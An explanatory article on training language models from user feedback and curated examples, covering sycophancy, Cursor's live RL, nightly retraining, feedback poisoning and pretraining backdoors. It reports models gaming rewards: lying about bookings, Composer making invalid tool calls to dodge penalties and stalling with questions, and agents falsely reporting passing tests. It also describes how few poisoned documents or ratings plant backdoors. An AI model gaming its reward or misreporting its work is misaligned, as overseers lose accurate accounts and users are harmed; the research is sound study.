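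Average scores can hide such a fault. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored the same as the original on public tests for sycophancy and toxic language. The flattery in GPT-4o was easier to spot because so many people encountered it. A small share of a popular product's users can still be many people. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, though that figure doesn't show that ChatGPT had learned to target anyone.

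Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. In the first, they mixed ordinary safety examples into every round of training. Even when these examples made up as much as 75% of the data, they reduced the harmful behaviour only a little. But the examples improved scores on the public tests, so a developer who relied on those scores might have thought the problem was solved.

The second remedy was to filter the training conversations with another model, GPT-4o-mini, which removed those where it judged the chatbot's behaviour harmful, even if the user had rated them highly. This often reduced the harm, though none of the four versions tested was consistently best. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from learning to lie about bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of travelling instead, which the filter was worse at recognising. In the therapy setting, the filter caught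 most of the harmful conversations, but the model still became harmful by training on borderline ones that had passed. A filter that misses some harmful conversations is especially risky here, because the reward pushes the model towards the behaviour it misses.

No real people took part in these experiments, and Williams and colleagues concede that the advice setting is unrealistic, so the results can't show how often real users would reward such behaviour. They do show that a system can get good ratings from most users and still harm the rest.

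### Cursor's training on working programmers

The best case for training on approval comes from programming, where users can often tell fairly quickly whether the work is any good. The company Cursor makes a code editor with a feature called Tab, which suggests the programmer's next edit. The programmer presses the Tab key to accept it. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how they turned that choice into a reward, using a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

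0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so the model gets a higher reward by making no suggestion when it is likely to be wrong. The real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and whether it leads to further ones. Cursor repeated the training in cycles of one and a half to two hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Multiplying the two changes (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) suggests that programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before but dismissed far fewer.

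Composer, Cursor's coding agent, does longer jobs that involve reading and editing files and running commands, so its user has more to judge. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026), Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how they train it on real use as well as in the usual simulated coding environments. They argue that a simulation can copy the computer quite well but is much worse at copying the person directing the work.

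Each cycle takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from people using the current version and converts their responses into rewards. It adjusts the model's parameters, runs tests to catch any serious decline, and releases the new version if the results are good. Speed matters because feedback is most useful for training the version that received it. The feedback is noisy, so each update needs a lot of data.

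In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response delays fell by 10.3%. These gains are small but useful, and they were measured while people did their own work. They don't prove that the code was better, because the first two measures are close to what the training rewarded, and an edit with a hidden security flaw can stay in the code for years.

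Composer also found ways to cheat. The agent calls tools to do things like open a file, and some of its calls are invalid. Cursor originally left examples with invalid calls out of the training data. Composer learned to make an invalid call when it was likely to fail at a task, because the failure then didn't count against it. Cursor fixed this by keeping these examples and counting them as bad.

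In the second case, part of the reward depended on the edits that Composer made, so a bad edit could lower its score and avoiding the edit prevented that loss. Composer began to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Such questions are often welcome, but the reward never favoured doing the work over asking more questions. Cursor noticed through monitoring that the rate of editing was falling, and changed the reward until the rate stabilised. Without that change, the rate would have dropped steeply. At Meta, a model that predicted thumbs-up ratings had the opposite bias, against clarifying questions, so the direction of such an error depends on the details of the reward.

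A single score at the end of a long job is also an imprecise way to correct one mistake. For the later Composer 2.5, Cursor inserts a hint, such as a list of available tools, at the point where the error occurred. It then trains the model on that step alone by self-distillation, using the hint in place of a user's reply.

### Can real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training than in simulation, because the model can exploit any weakness in how the company collects and scores its data. But they argue that it is also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, whereas in live training, users who need working code will object, so each attempt to cheat is in effect a bug report.

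Some evidence supports this. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano says that models sometimes detect a simulated environment and try tricks there that they don't use in production. Meta also found a fault through live testing of its AI characters that its reward model had scored as a success. The reward model, trained on user traffic, rated version 12's answers higher than its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. But when real users tried version 12, usage fell by 2.9%.

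In the GPT-4o case, however, real users tried the faulty model before its release and preferred it. The A/B test couldn't reveal the flattery as a problem because flattery was part of what people liked. The wider public objected within days, but mostly through complaints rather than the ratings OpenAI had used as a reward. OpenAI's testers had noticed the problem earlier by asking how the model ought to behave.

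Cursor's argument therefore holds best for faults that users notice and dislike. A programmer whose code won't run has a reason to complain whatever the agent's manner, but a person who asks whether a business plan is good may not find out for months whether the answer was right. Programming has hidden faults too. An agent that falsely reports a successful test resembles the chatbot that lied about the booking. Jackson and colleagues state that the reward must truly capture what users want, but even then, what users want at the time may not be good for them.

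Cursor's two cases of cheating also support the argument less than they first seem to. In the first, real tasks were failing, but Cursor discarded that evidence under its own rule. In the second, Jackson and colleagues credit monitoring for the discovery and don't mention complaints. Users' objections can correct a model only if the system records them and someone reviews them.

Fast update cycles can help with repairs, but they also leave little time for users to object. OpenAI took about two days after the rollout to conclude that its update had gone wrong, and a five-hour cycle could produce nine new versions in that time. Frequent changes may also make a product less predictable. In *Extreme fluctuations in Composer 2 performance* (2026), a post on Cursor's forum, a user suspected that the five-hourly updates were causing uneven performance.

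Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to take on longer jobs. People would then respond less often, but they would be judging a finished result. Those judgments should be more informative than reactions to single edits, as long as people check the work and report its failures plainly. Some users reply politely even when the work has failed.

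## Deciding which user interactions to learn from

A developer who trains on user interactions still has to choose which ones to use. Rejecting an interaction gives it a weight of 0 in training, so this choice is a form of curation even when all the material comes from the public. The choice is easy to get wrong. For example, if a user politely thanks an assistant for a failed attempt and the developer counts the thanks as approval, training makes the same failure more likely.

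### Retraining a model every night

Most studies of models that learn from their own work cover only one or a few rounds of training. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) followed small models through up to a year of simulated days. The models were Qwen3 versions with 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters, small enough to run on a phone or laptop, so a user's data can stay on the device.

Each model attempted 30 tasks a day. A judge, either a fixed rule or another model, accepted some attempts as lessons. Each night, the computer trained the model on the new lessons and again on recent ones. This training changed only an adapter, a small set of extra parameters attached to the fixed original model. Regular exams tested the model on tasks it never trained on. Kongsilp completed 127 such runs, most lasting 14 days.

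Most runs used WebShop, a simulated online shop where the model searches for a product that fits a request and buys it. The exam score, from 0 to 100, measures how well the purchases match the requests. The 0.6-billion-parameter model started at about 13. Kongsilp first compared five conditions, with up to five runs of each:

| What decides which attempts become lessons | What it can see | Average score on day 14 |
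|---|---|---|
| The true outcome | The shop's own score for the purchase | 63 |
| The user's verdict | The kind of reaction the user gave, read without error | 42 |
| The model itself | Its own steps and purchase | 27 |
| The model itself, with feedback | The same, plus the user's words | 23 |
| Nothing (no training) | – | 14 |

The true outcome serves as an upper bound because a deployed system seldom has access to it. The models that judged their own attempts improved almost as fast at first, averaging 55 on day 7 without the user's words and 45 with them. By day 14, every one of these runs had fallen below its day-7 score.

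More time didn't help. In five year-long runs, the scores of models that judged themselves using the user's words peaked at about 52 around day 6, were back at 15 by day 14 and ended the year at 5. In a single run judged by the true outcome, the score stayed between 55 and 64 from day 14 on. Kongsilp also tried four adapter designs, some meant to protect earlier learning, but scores declined with all four.

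The models learned a simple skill, which was to buy something before running out of steps. The untrained model did so in only 19% of exam tasks and usually ran out of steps. After two weeks of lessons chosen by the true outcome, it bought something in 99% of tasks, but its purchases matched the requests no better than before. Models whose scores collapsed had mostly stopped buying. Subtler skills may be gained and lost differently.

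### Polite reactions to failure

Kongsilp then moved the decision from the learning model to a separate classifier, which reads the user's request and reaction but not the work itself. The classifier's parameters stay fixed, so the learning model can't change how it is judged. The classifier can also abstain, in which case the model learns nothing from the attempt.

An early version worked fairly well with simulated shoppers who reacted plainly to each purchase. It accepted at most seven lessons per 14-day run, while runs that used the true outcome accepted about 250. Its runs still averaged 40, compared with 16 for self-judging runs with the same shoppers. A few correct lessons were enough to teach the shop's basic routine.

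The next shoppers behaved more like people, and some gave up politely, replied vaguely or moved on without comment. Kongsilp built a new classifier for them to rate only how good the result was, and trained it on a larger model's judgements of about 48,000 reactions. Three of the five runs with this classifier collapsed to between 0 and 3 on the first day and never recovered. Each had learned from one to three attempts in which the shopper gave up politely and the classifier recorded a success. In one, the model bought nothing for a shopper who wanted loafers. The shopper wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me" and left, and the classifier gave the attempt its top score. The other two runs reached 55 and 57, close to the upper bound of 62.

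A later classifier first checks whether the user's reaction is a clear verdict on the result. It abstains if the reaction is sarcasm, hedging, silence or thanks for the effort. Kongsilp compared this two-step classifier with the earlier one-step classifier on recorded reactions. The two-step classifier read 1.0% of the reactions in which users gave up or complained politely as success, compared with 15.8% for the one-step classifier. However, it also recognised fewer plain acceptances, 59% compared with 70%.

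With the two-question classifier, four of five runs scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, near the upper bound of 63. The fifth collapsed after learning from a single give-up on the first night. By day 60, the other four had fallen to between 9 and 22, about as low as the self-judging runs, while the upper bound had hardly changed.

The cause of this fade is unknown. At most a tenth of the lessons in those four runs were failures. The runs had only about two lessons a day, compared with about 20 when the true outcome was the judge, but runs with the early classifier had held their gains for two weeks with even fewer. Kongsilp proposes limiting the true-outcome judge to two lessons a day to test whether having too few lessons caused the fade.

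A larger classifier wouldn't necessarily interpret users' reactions more accurately. The 32-billion-parameter model that supplied the training judgements also wrote some of the difficult reactions, but when it later classified them, it counted about half of the politely unhappy ones and half of the sarcastic ones as approval.

### When the user cannot see the result

The simulated shoppers always knew whether the purchase was right. In τ²-bench, a customer-service test, the agent changes flights, orders or phone plans for a customer played by another model. Success depends on database records that the customer never sees.

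Here the two-question classifier interpreted the reactions correctly but still accepted bad training examples. In 80% of the conversations it accepted, the agent had failed and the customer had sincerely thanked it. One customer asked to cancel all upcoming flights and said that everything was perfect, although the agent hadn't completed the task. No classifier can infer from a user's reaction something the user didn't know. Over 30 days, the share of exam tasks that the 1.7-billion-parameter model completed fell from 23% to 4%.

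Even training only on interactions that had truly succeeded lowered the model's overall score, from 23% to 13%. About three quarters of these interactions came from airline tasks, where the model succeeded most often. Its airline score rose from 28% to 35%, but its score on phone support, which it never practised, fell from 32% to 10%. Learning only from successes may therefore improve a model at what it already does well while making it worse at other tasks. The evidence is thin, because each condition had only three runs, the tests were small, and there was no comparison run without training.

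### How much a few bad lessons matter

Across 97 of the 14-day shopping runs, models that learned from a larger share of failed attempts tended to end with lower scores. The rank correlation was −0.81, where −1 would mean that a larger share of failures always went with a lower score. This is partly circular, because a model that has already collapsed produces only failures to learn from. The correlation weakens to −0.61 without the runs judged by the true outcome, which included no failed attempts in training and had high scores.

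The first night gives a cleaner comparison because every run started at about the same level. Seven of the 20 shopping runs with a reaction classifier learned from a failure that night, and six of them ended between 0 and 3. Of the other 13, only one ended below 28, and it had never accepted a lesson.

All the users were simulated, and Kongsilp designed the shoppers. Kongsilp wrote the two-question classifier's guidelines after seeing the polite give-ups cause problems, and included an almost identical example in them, so the classifier's success with those shoppers isn't an independent test. Unlike the models in the true-outcome runs, the self-judging models retried failed tasks and trained on the results, which may explain part of the gap. Larger models may judge their own work better.

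Kongsilp advises trusting a user's verdict only where the user could check the result, abstaining when a reaction is unclear, and adding verified outcomes where they exist. A system could also learn from what people do later, such as returning a purchase or cancelling a booking. Cursor does something similar by measuring how many of its agent's edits stay in the code. Politeness doesn't distort these actions, but they can happen long after the interaction.

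### Keeping a lesson to the situations it fits

Accepting or rejecting a whole interaction is imprecise because one user reply can contain several lessons. A user might correct a fact, ask for a kitchen analogy and then request a poem about something else. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents SLIFT, a method that splits such replies into parts and decides how widely each part should apply.

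The test compares each part of the reply with the original request. Let V be the set of fully valid answers to the request, and V(c) the set of those that also satisfy part c.

- If V(c) = V, every valid answer must satisfy c. The factual correction belongs here, and the model should learn it as default behaviour.
- If V(c) is smaller than V but not empty, c is an optional refinement, like the kitchen analogy. The model should apply it only where it fits.
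- If c is unclear, conflicts with the request or asks for something else, like the poem, the model learns nothing from it.

The original model does the sorting, so the method needs no stronger teacher. Li and colleagues then train two adapters. The first learns the requirements by self-distillation, as in the work of Kleine Buening and colleagues, but only from the required parts of the reply. An extra loss term discourages other changes to the model's behaviour. The second receives a request and the first adapter's answer, and learns either to leave the answer unchanged or to suggest a small revision.

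Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 15,000 real exchanges from WildFB, a collection based on the WildChat logs. They also applied self-distillation to the same exchanges, using each user's whole reply. The scores are percentages.

| Test | Before training | SLIFT | Self-distillation from whole replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 82.6 | 86.4 | 79.8 |
| Win rate against another model's answers (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 44.5 | 47.7 | 41.8 |
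| Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 62.3 | 62.2 | 60.5 |

Training on whole replies lowered all three scores. Kleine Buening and colleagues had reported small gains from it, but their best results came from conversations weighted towards complaints and corrections, whereas Li and colleagues drew their exchanges at random.

Separating the two kinds of lesson raised the average score of a 14-billion-parameter model on a set of tasks with simulated feedback. It scored 53.2 with the full method and 51.1 when the researchers taught it the optional refinements as defaults. Teaching the model when to leave an answer unchanged mattered more. Without examples of answers that needed no revision, its score for following instructions was 57.6 instead of 69.7. In the full method, the second adapter changed fewer than a fifth of the answers on any test, and none on the knowledge test.

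Li and colleagues also measured how often users gave feedback that a model could use. A separate model checked whether each user's first reply was relevant, specific and actionable, and whether it explained the problem. Simulated users met all four conditions in 97.0% of tasks, compared with 50.4% for real users. Matching the two groups by kind of task barely narrowed the gap, so experiments with simulated users, including Kongsilp's, probably make learning from feedback look easier than it is.

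Sorting by scope offers little protection against lies. The model can use only its own knowledge to tell a false correction from a true one, so a plausible lie about a subject it knows little about could become default behaviour.

### Telling helpers from trolls

Hostile users were an obvious concern after Tay, and Ju, Xu and colleagues at Meta tested ways of filtering them out in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022). They trained a small classifier to tell safe messages from unsafe ones, using 200 messages labelled by simulated users. Helpers labelled their messages correctly, and trolls gave the wrong label 80% of the time. The classifier's error rate was 4% with helpers alone and 31% when half the users were trolls.

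The best filter used each person's record. It worked in three steps:

1. Train classifiers on part of the data and use them to predict the labels in the rest.
2. Remove every user whose labels disagree with the predictions too often.
3. Among the remaining users, remove the individual labels that disagree.

This cut the error rate to 12%. Judging each message on its own gave 19%, and a perfect filter would have given 8%. Removing whole users without the last step gave 23%, partly because it discarded the correct labels that trolls sometimes supplied. Even the best filter had a precision of only 54%, with a recall of 83%, so it caught most of the bad examples but also discarded many good ones.

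No filter worked against trolls who sent only disguised abuse and always labelled it safe. The filter that worked best against ordinary trolls raised the error rate to 28%, from 21% with no filter. Ju and colleagues suggest that these trolls were hard to filter out partly because the data contained no correctly labelled examples of disguised abuse.

The researchers also tested the idea on 527 messages from BlenderBot 3's real users. A filter that used a person's other messages again identified bad messages more accurately than one that judged each message alone. They didn't test whether errors would build up over repeated rounds of training. The approach also needs several messages from each person, so a troll who opened many accounts would be harder to catch.

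### One user's ratings

The GPT-4o update showed that sincere ratings can make a model's behavior worse. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) found that insincere ratings from a single user, who can only write prompts and rate the answers, can change a model for everyone.

Developers had reasons to think this unlikely. They expected other people's ratings to dilute one user's, they thought ratings affected a model's style more than its knowledge, and users can't write the answers they rate. Hillel and colleagues tested these assumptions on open models with 7 billion parameters. In most experiments, they mixed 200 malicious ratings with 1,800 ordinary ones and trained the models on the mixture.

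The trained model chose a false statement about an invented animal in up to 65% of two-option questions, compared with 5% before training. For false financial news, the figure rose from 34% to 81%. When asked to write code, the model included a planted security flaw in 60% of its answers. Its scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed.

Diluting the malicious ratings helped less than expected. With 100 malicious ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest this is because the malicious ratings all push the model in the same direction, while ordinary ratings mostly concern other subjects and don't cancel them out.

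The effect on facts was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. With moderate amounts of malicious feedback, it went back to its original answers, and even when 5,000 of 10,000 ratings were malicious, it gave the false answer only 16% of the time. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports a similar gap in two models, which learned to prefer the planted answer in nearly all the poisoned training examples but carried this preference over only partly to new prompts. Insecure code may have been easier to plant because the model could already write it, so training only had to make it more likely.

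These experiments don't show how vulnerable commercial chatbots are, because companies may have safeguards that outsiders can't test, and many combine ratings with other rewards. Hillel and colleagues reported the weakness to major providers and called for stronger auditing of user feedback. Limiting how much any single account can contribute on one subject is another plausible safeguard, although they didn't test it.

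### How few documents can affect pretraining

Attackers can similarly corrupt pretraining data by planting web pages. Researchers worry especially about backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a certain phrase. Ordinary tests are unlikely to include the phrase, so the model looks normal.

Earlier studies assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, to poison a model. Larger models would then be harder to poison, because they train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training data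 to create a harmless backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after a particular phrase.

The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made almost no difference, possibly because larger models need fewer examples to learn something, which offsets the dilution. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. A share of 0.1% would have required about 155,000 documents of the same length.

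The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data during fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that made a model answer harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. For a given number of poisoned examples, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the attack's success rate.

Anthropic cautions that the pretraining result may not hold for larger models or for more complex behaviours, such as writing insecure code, which earlier researchers found harder to plant. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their pretraining backdoors survive post-training. An attacker also has to get the documents into the training data. Anthropic considers this a bigger obstacle than writing them, though Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could tamper with up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text.

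### Defences against planted material

*Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes defences against planted material that remove suspicious examples before training, favour reliable examples during training, or use a small set of trusted data to detect or repair a poisoned model afterwards.

Anthropic argues that defenders have some advantage because attackers must choose their documents first, and developers can then inspect both the data and the finished model. But finding those documents is difficult at scale. In a collection as large as Olmo 3's final set of web pages, 250 documents would be about one in 12.6 million. Rules like Olmo's that remove garbled text might catch gibberish documents, but fluent text with a harmful purpose could pass them.

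User feedback is easier to screen than web pages in one respect. A company usually knows which account each rating came from and can examine that account's record, as Ju and colleagues did, whereas web pages often have no reliable author to check.

Further training on clean text can weaken a backdoor that has already formed. Souly and colleagues found that this happened slowly in a model with 6.9 billion parameters, and that the speed depended on how the poisoned examples had been spread through the earlier training. They couldn't identify a rule for how much clean training is enough.

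## Training on curated examples before freer learning

Developers also choose the order in which they train a model on different data. Most start with material they have selected, and only later let the model learn from its own attempts or from users. Early examples can enable the model to complete tasks it otherwise never would, but they can also limit it to one approach.

### Two meanings of "supervised"

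People often call this early stage "supervised", which can mean two things. In machine learning, it means that the model learns from example answers, as in supervised fine-tuning. In ordinary speech, it means that somebody is watching, as when developers can test a model and hold it back before the public uses it.

Training a model on example answers and finishing its training before release are separate choices. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero without giving it any example answers to imitate after pretraining, but did all of the training before release, where its developers could follow every step. A chatbot that retrained itself each night on its users' corrections would have example answers to learn from, but would keep changing after release. Example answers change what a model is likely to write, while testing only lets developers reject a bad version.

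### Why the starting point matters

Reinforcement learning strengthens the better outputs among those the model produces, so it needs the model to produce a good one at least occasionally. If each attempt at a problem has a probability p of being right, the chance that 16 attempts include at least one right answer is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁶

When p is 0.1%, this is only 1.6%. If early training raises p to 5%, it is 56%.

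GRPO, a common method, has the model attempt each problem several times and scores each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward from its own. If one attempt in 16 is right and earns a reward of 1, the average is about 0.06, so the right answer scores +0.94 and each wrong one −0.06. (Some versions then rescale these numbers.) If all 16 are wrong, every attempt scores 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem. This happens often. In *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026), a 4-billion-parameter model had 32 attempts at each problem in a large mathematics collection and solved fewer than half of the problems. Adding easier problems didn't help with the hard ones, because training concentrated on what the model could already solve.

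In *Primitives and Paths*, Anqi Qu (2026) tested how many curated examples it takes to get past this obstacle. The task used two operations on a five-digit string, moving the first digit to the end and adding three to the first digit. Three small models learned each operation almost perfectly, but the test problems required sequences of two to four operations that included both. Some versions of each model trained on 100 or 300 examples of such sequences before reinforcement learning, which was the same for all versions. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts before and after reinforcement learning.

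| Example sequences | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 → 0 | 0 → 47.6 | 0 → 0 |
| 100 | 6.4 → 45.2 | 54.8 → 97.9 | 4.6 → 31.1 |
| 300 | 75.1 → 98.8 | 96.0 → 98.9 | 19.2 → 86.8 |

Without examples, two of the models never improved. Gemma improved because, according to its logs, it had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts before reinforcement learning. Those rare successes were enough for it to learn from, although it had scored zero on the test problems.

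A little early exposure can also determine whether reinforcement learning carries a skill into a particular setting. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained models with 100 million parameters on invented arithmetic stories, so they knew exactly what each model's training data contained. They varied how much of the pretraining data consisted of simple two-step problems in one story setting. At 0.1% or less, reinforcement learning did not carry the model's skills into that setting. At 1%, the model learned to solve even 20-step problems there.

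### The penalty for moving away

Developers often add a penalty that keeps the model near its starting point during reinforcement learning. The objective is then to maximise

average reward − β · KL(model, starting model)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model has moved. It is the average, over the answers the model now gives, of log(q/p), where q is an answer's present probability and p its probability under the starting model. The number β sets the price of moving. The ideal solution gives each answer a probability proportional to

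p · e^(reward/β)

If right answers earn a reward of 1, wrong answers earn 0 and β is 0.2, training multiplies the odds of a right answer by e⁵, or about 148. A model that started with a 5% chance of answering correctly ends at 89%, while one that started at 0.1% ends at only 13%. An answer with a starting probability of zero stays at zero.

The formula also implies that two answers with the same reward keep the same ratio of probabilities as in the starting model. The penalty therefore preserves habits that the reward ignores, whether good or bad. If one in five of the starting model's right answers is rude and the reward checks only correctness, one in five right answers will still be rude after training.

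In practice, the penalty for moving away from the starting model can be weak or absent. DeepSeek set the penalty's weight, β, to 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 updates, while Qu and colleagues left the penalty out.

### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

The best-known case for training without human examples comes from the board game Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, first learned to predict human moves in about 30 million positions, then improved by playing against versions of itself. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in October 2017, started with only the rules and at first played at random. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee.

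DeepMind had also redesigned the network and the way the program searched for moves, so this score doesn't show that human games had held AlphaGo back. The company made a closer comparison by training AlphaGo Zero's network on human games alone. That version was better at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero could beat it after a day of self-play. Neither comparison shows how strong the new network would have become if it had trained on human games first and then through self-play.

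### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a similar pair of language models, but both started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had already trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, including a great deal of mathematics and code. Some of the web pages in that data contained answers written by OpenAI's models. The "Zero" in DeepSeek-R1-Zero means only that the model was trained without supervised fine-tuning.

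DeepSeek-R1-Zero went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct final answers and reasoning kept separate from the answer. Over 10,400 updates, its score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its reasoning grew longer, and it increasingly checked its own steps and tried alternatives. But the reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, and the model was weak at writing and general questions.

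For DeepSeek-R1, the company first fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand worked examples. To get these, it collected solutions from DeepSeek-R1-Zero and kept the correct, readable ones. People rewrote some in a conversational style, another model rewrote more in the same way, and people checked the results. The curated examples therefore came from freer learning. The company then applied reinforcement learning with an extra reward for staying in one language, fine-tuned the model again on both reasoning and general material, and finished with reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness.

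| Test (score in %) | R1-Zero | Base model after worked examples | After first reinforcement learning | Finished R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 83.3 |
| Win rate against another model's answers (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 87.6 |
| American mathematics competition (AIME 2024) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
| Chinese mathematics olympiad (CNMO 2024) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 78.8 |
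| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.5 |
| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 65.9 |

Training on worked examples fixed much of what made DeepSeek-R1-Zero awkward to use. The model trained only on those examples scored well below R1-Zero in mathematics, but reinforcement learning closed most of that gap. The finished R1 still scored lower than R1-Zero on the Chinese mathematics olympiad and on graduate-level science. The examples may not be the cause, since the language reward also lowered performance slightly and R1 went through several further training stages.

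DeepSeek used the curated examples mainly to make a better product. People find reasoning more engaging when it reads like someone thinking aloud in the first person, and the company acknowledged that this style may lead users to trust the model more than they should.

### What lets free learning succeed in games and mathematics

In Go and competition mathematics, a program can check exactly, and with little computation, whether an attempt succeeded. The model can therefore make an enormous number of attempts, and it is hard to score well without solving the task. Every game of Go also has a winner, so even games between random players provide a useful training signal, and self-play supplies an equally strong opponent at every stage. In mathematics, every attempt at a problem may fail, so pretraining must first make the model good enough to find a correct answer some of the time.

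Many requests to an assistant lack these features. DeepSeek excluded even mathematical proofs from its reinforcement learning because their correctness was difficult to determine. For general requests, it used reward models, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 updates, because longer training with them led to reward hacking. For tasks without a reliable reward, it relied on human-annotated examples.

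### Composer 2

Composer 2, a version of Cursor's coding agent, shows how a company now combines the two kinds of learning. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company began with Kimi K2.5, an open model with about a trillion parameters, and continued its pretraining on a mixture consisting mostly of code. This stage had three phases:

1. Most of the training used passages of up to 32,000 tokens.
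2. A shorter phase extended this to 256,000 tokens, so that the model could handle large projects.
3. A brief round of supervised fine-tuning covered selected coding tasks.

Cursor then trained the model with reinforcement learning in simulated sessions that closely copied its own product. Later, it sampled harder tasks more often. It also added rewards for style and communication, and watched for odd habits, such as the model leaving long trains of thought in code comments. Cursor trains on live users after release.

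Cursor checked that the first stage helped the second by giving a smaller model three different amounts of continued pretraining, followed by the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The better a version predicted Cursor's own code beforehand, the higher the reward it reached. Zhang and colleagues found a similar benefit in arithmetic experiments. Splitting a fixed amount of computing between midtraining and reinforcement learning beat using it all for reinforcement learning by 10.8% on the hardest problems. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), a midtrained model kept a lead of about two points on a software test through 20 updates of reinforcement learning, but a single short run isn't enough to tell whether midtraining increases the later gains.

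### Do curated examples narrow later exploration?

DeepSeek skipped fine-tuning for R1-Zero because it suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model tried. Researchers test for such a limit by comparing how often a model succeeds in one attempt with how often it succeeds at least once in many. If the first rate rises while the second falls, the model has become more reliable but solves fewer of the problems across all its attempts.

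*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) compared reinforcement learning with and without prior fine-tuning, using a 1-billion-parameter model and grade-school mathematics. When reinforcement learning followed fine-tuning, the model's success rate in one attempt rose, but its success rate within 32 attempts fell slightly. Both rose when reinforcement learning started from the base model. Fine-tuning also lowered the model's scores on tests outside mathematics by 4 to 8 points, while reinforcement learning left those scores almost unchanged.

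One study concluded that fine-tuning, rather than reinforcement learning, limits exploration. The evidence is less clear-cut, because fine-tuning had itself considerably raised the rate of success within 32 attempts. Both stages also used the same questions, which left less for the model to discover during reinforcement learning.

The quality and variety of the examples matter too. When Bansal and colleagues supplied about 23 solutions to each question instead of one, fine-tuning alone gave the best results when the model had 32 attempts at each problem, and fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning gave the best results when it had only one. On harder competition problems, reinforcement learning from the base model did worse than fine-tuning, but it caught up after the researchers added 10 billion tokens of text rich in mathematics and reasoning to pretraining. A model four times as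 large scored higher but gained no more from reinforcement learning.

Repeating curated examples too many times can hurt later reinforcement learning. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters. Going through the same examples eight times gave better scores after fine-tuning than going through them twice, but visibly worse scores after reinforcement learning. Training only on short, easy examples had a similar effect. A team that picks the model with the best score after fine-tuning may therefore pick one that does worse after reinforcement learning. A model's error on examples it hadn't seen, and how often it solved a problem at least once in many attempts, predicted the final result better.

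*Scaling Generalist Data-Analytic Agents* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning narrowed the performance gaps between models with different amounts of fine-tuning but hardly ever changed their ranking.

Developers can also change how the model learns from examples. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) presents a gentler form of fine-tuning that keeps the model's outputs more varied. Models fine-tuned this way improved slowly at first during reinforcement learning, then overtook those given ordinary fine-tuning. *Entropy-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning via Adaptive Self-Distillation for Large Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning beats methods that merge the two, provided the fine-tuning preserves exploration.

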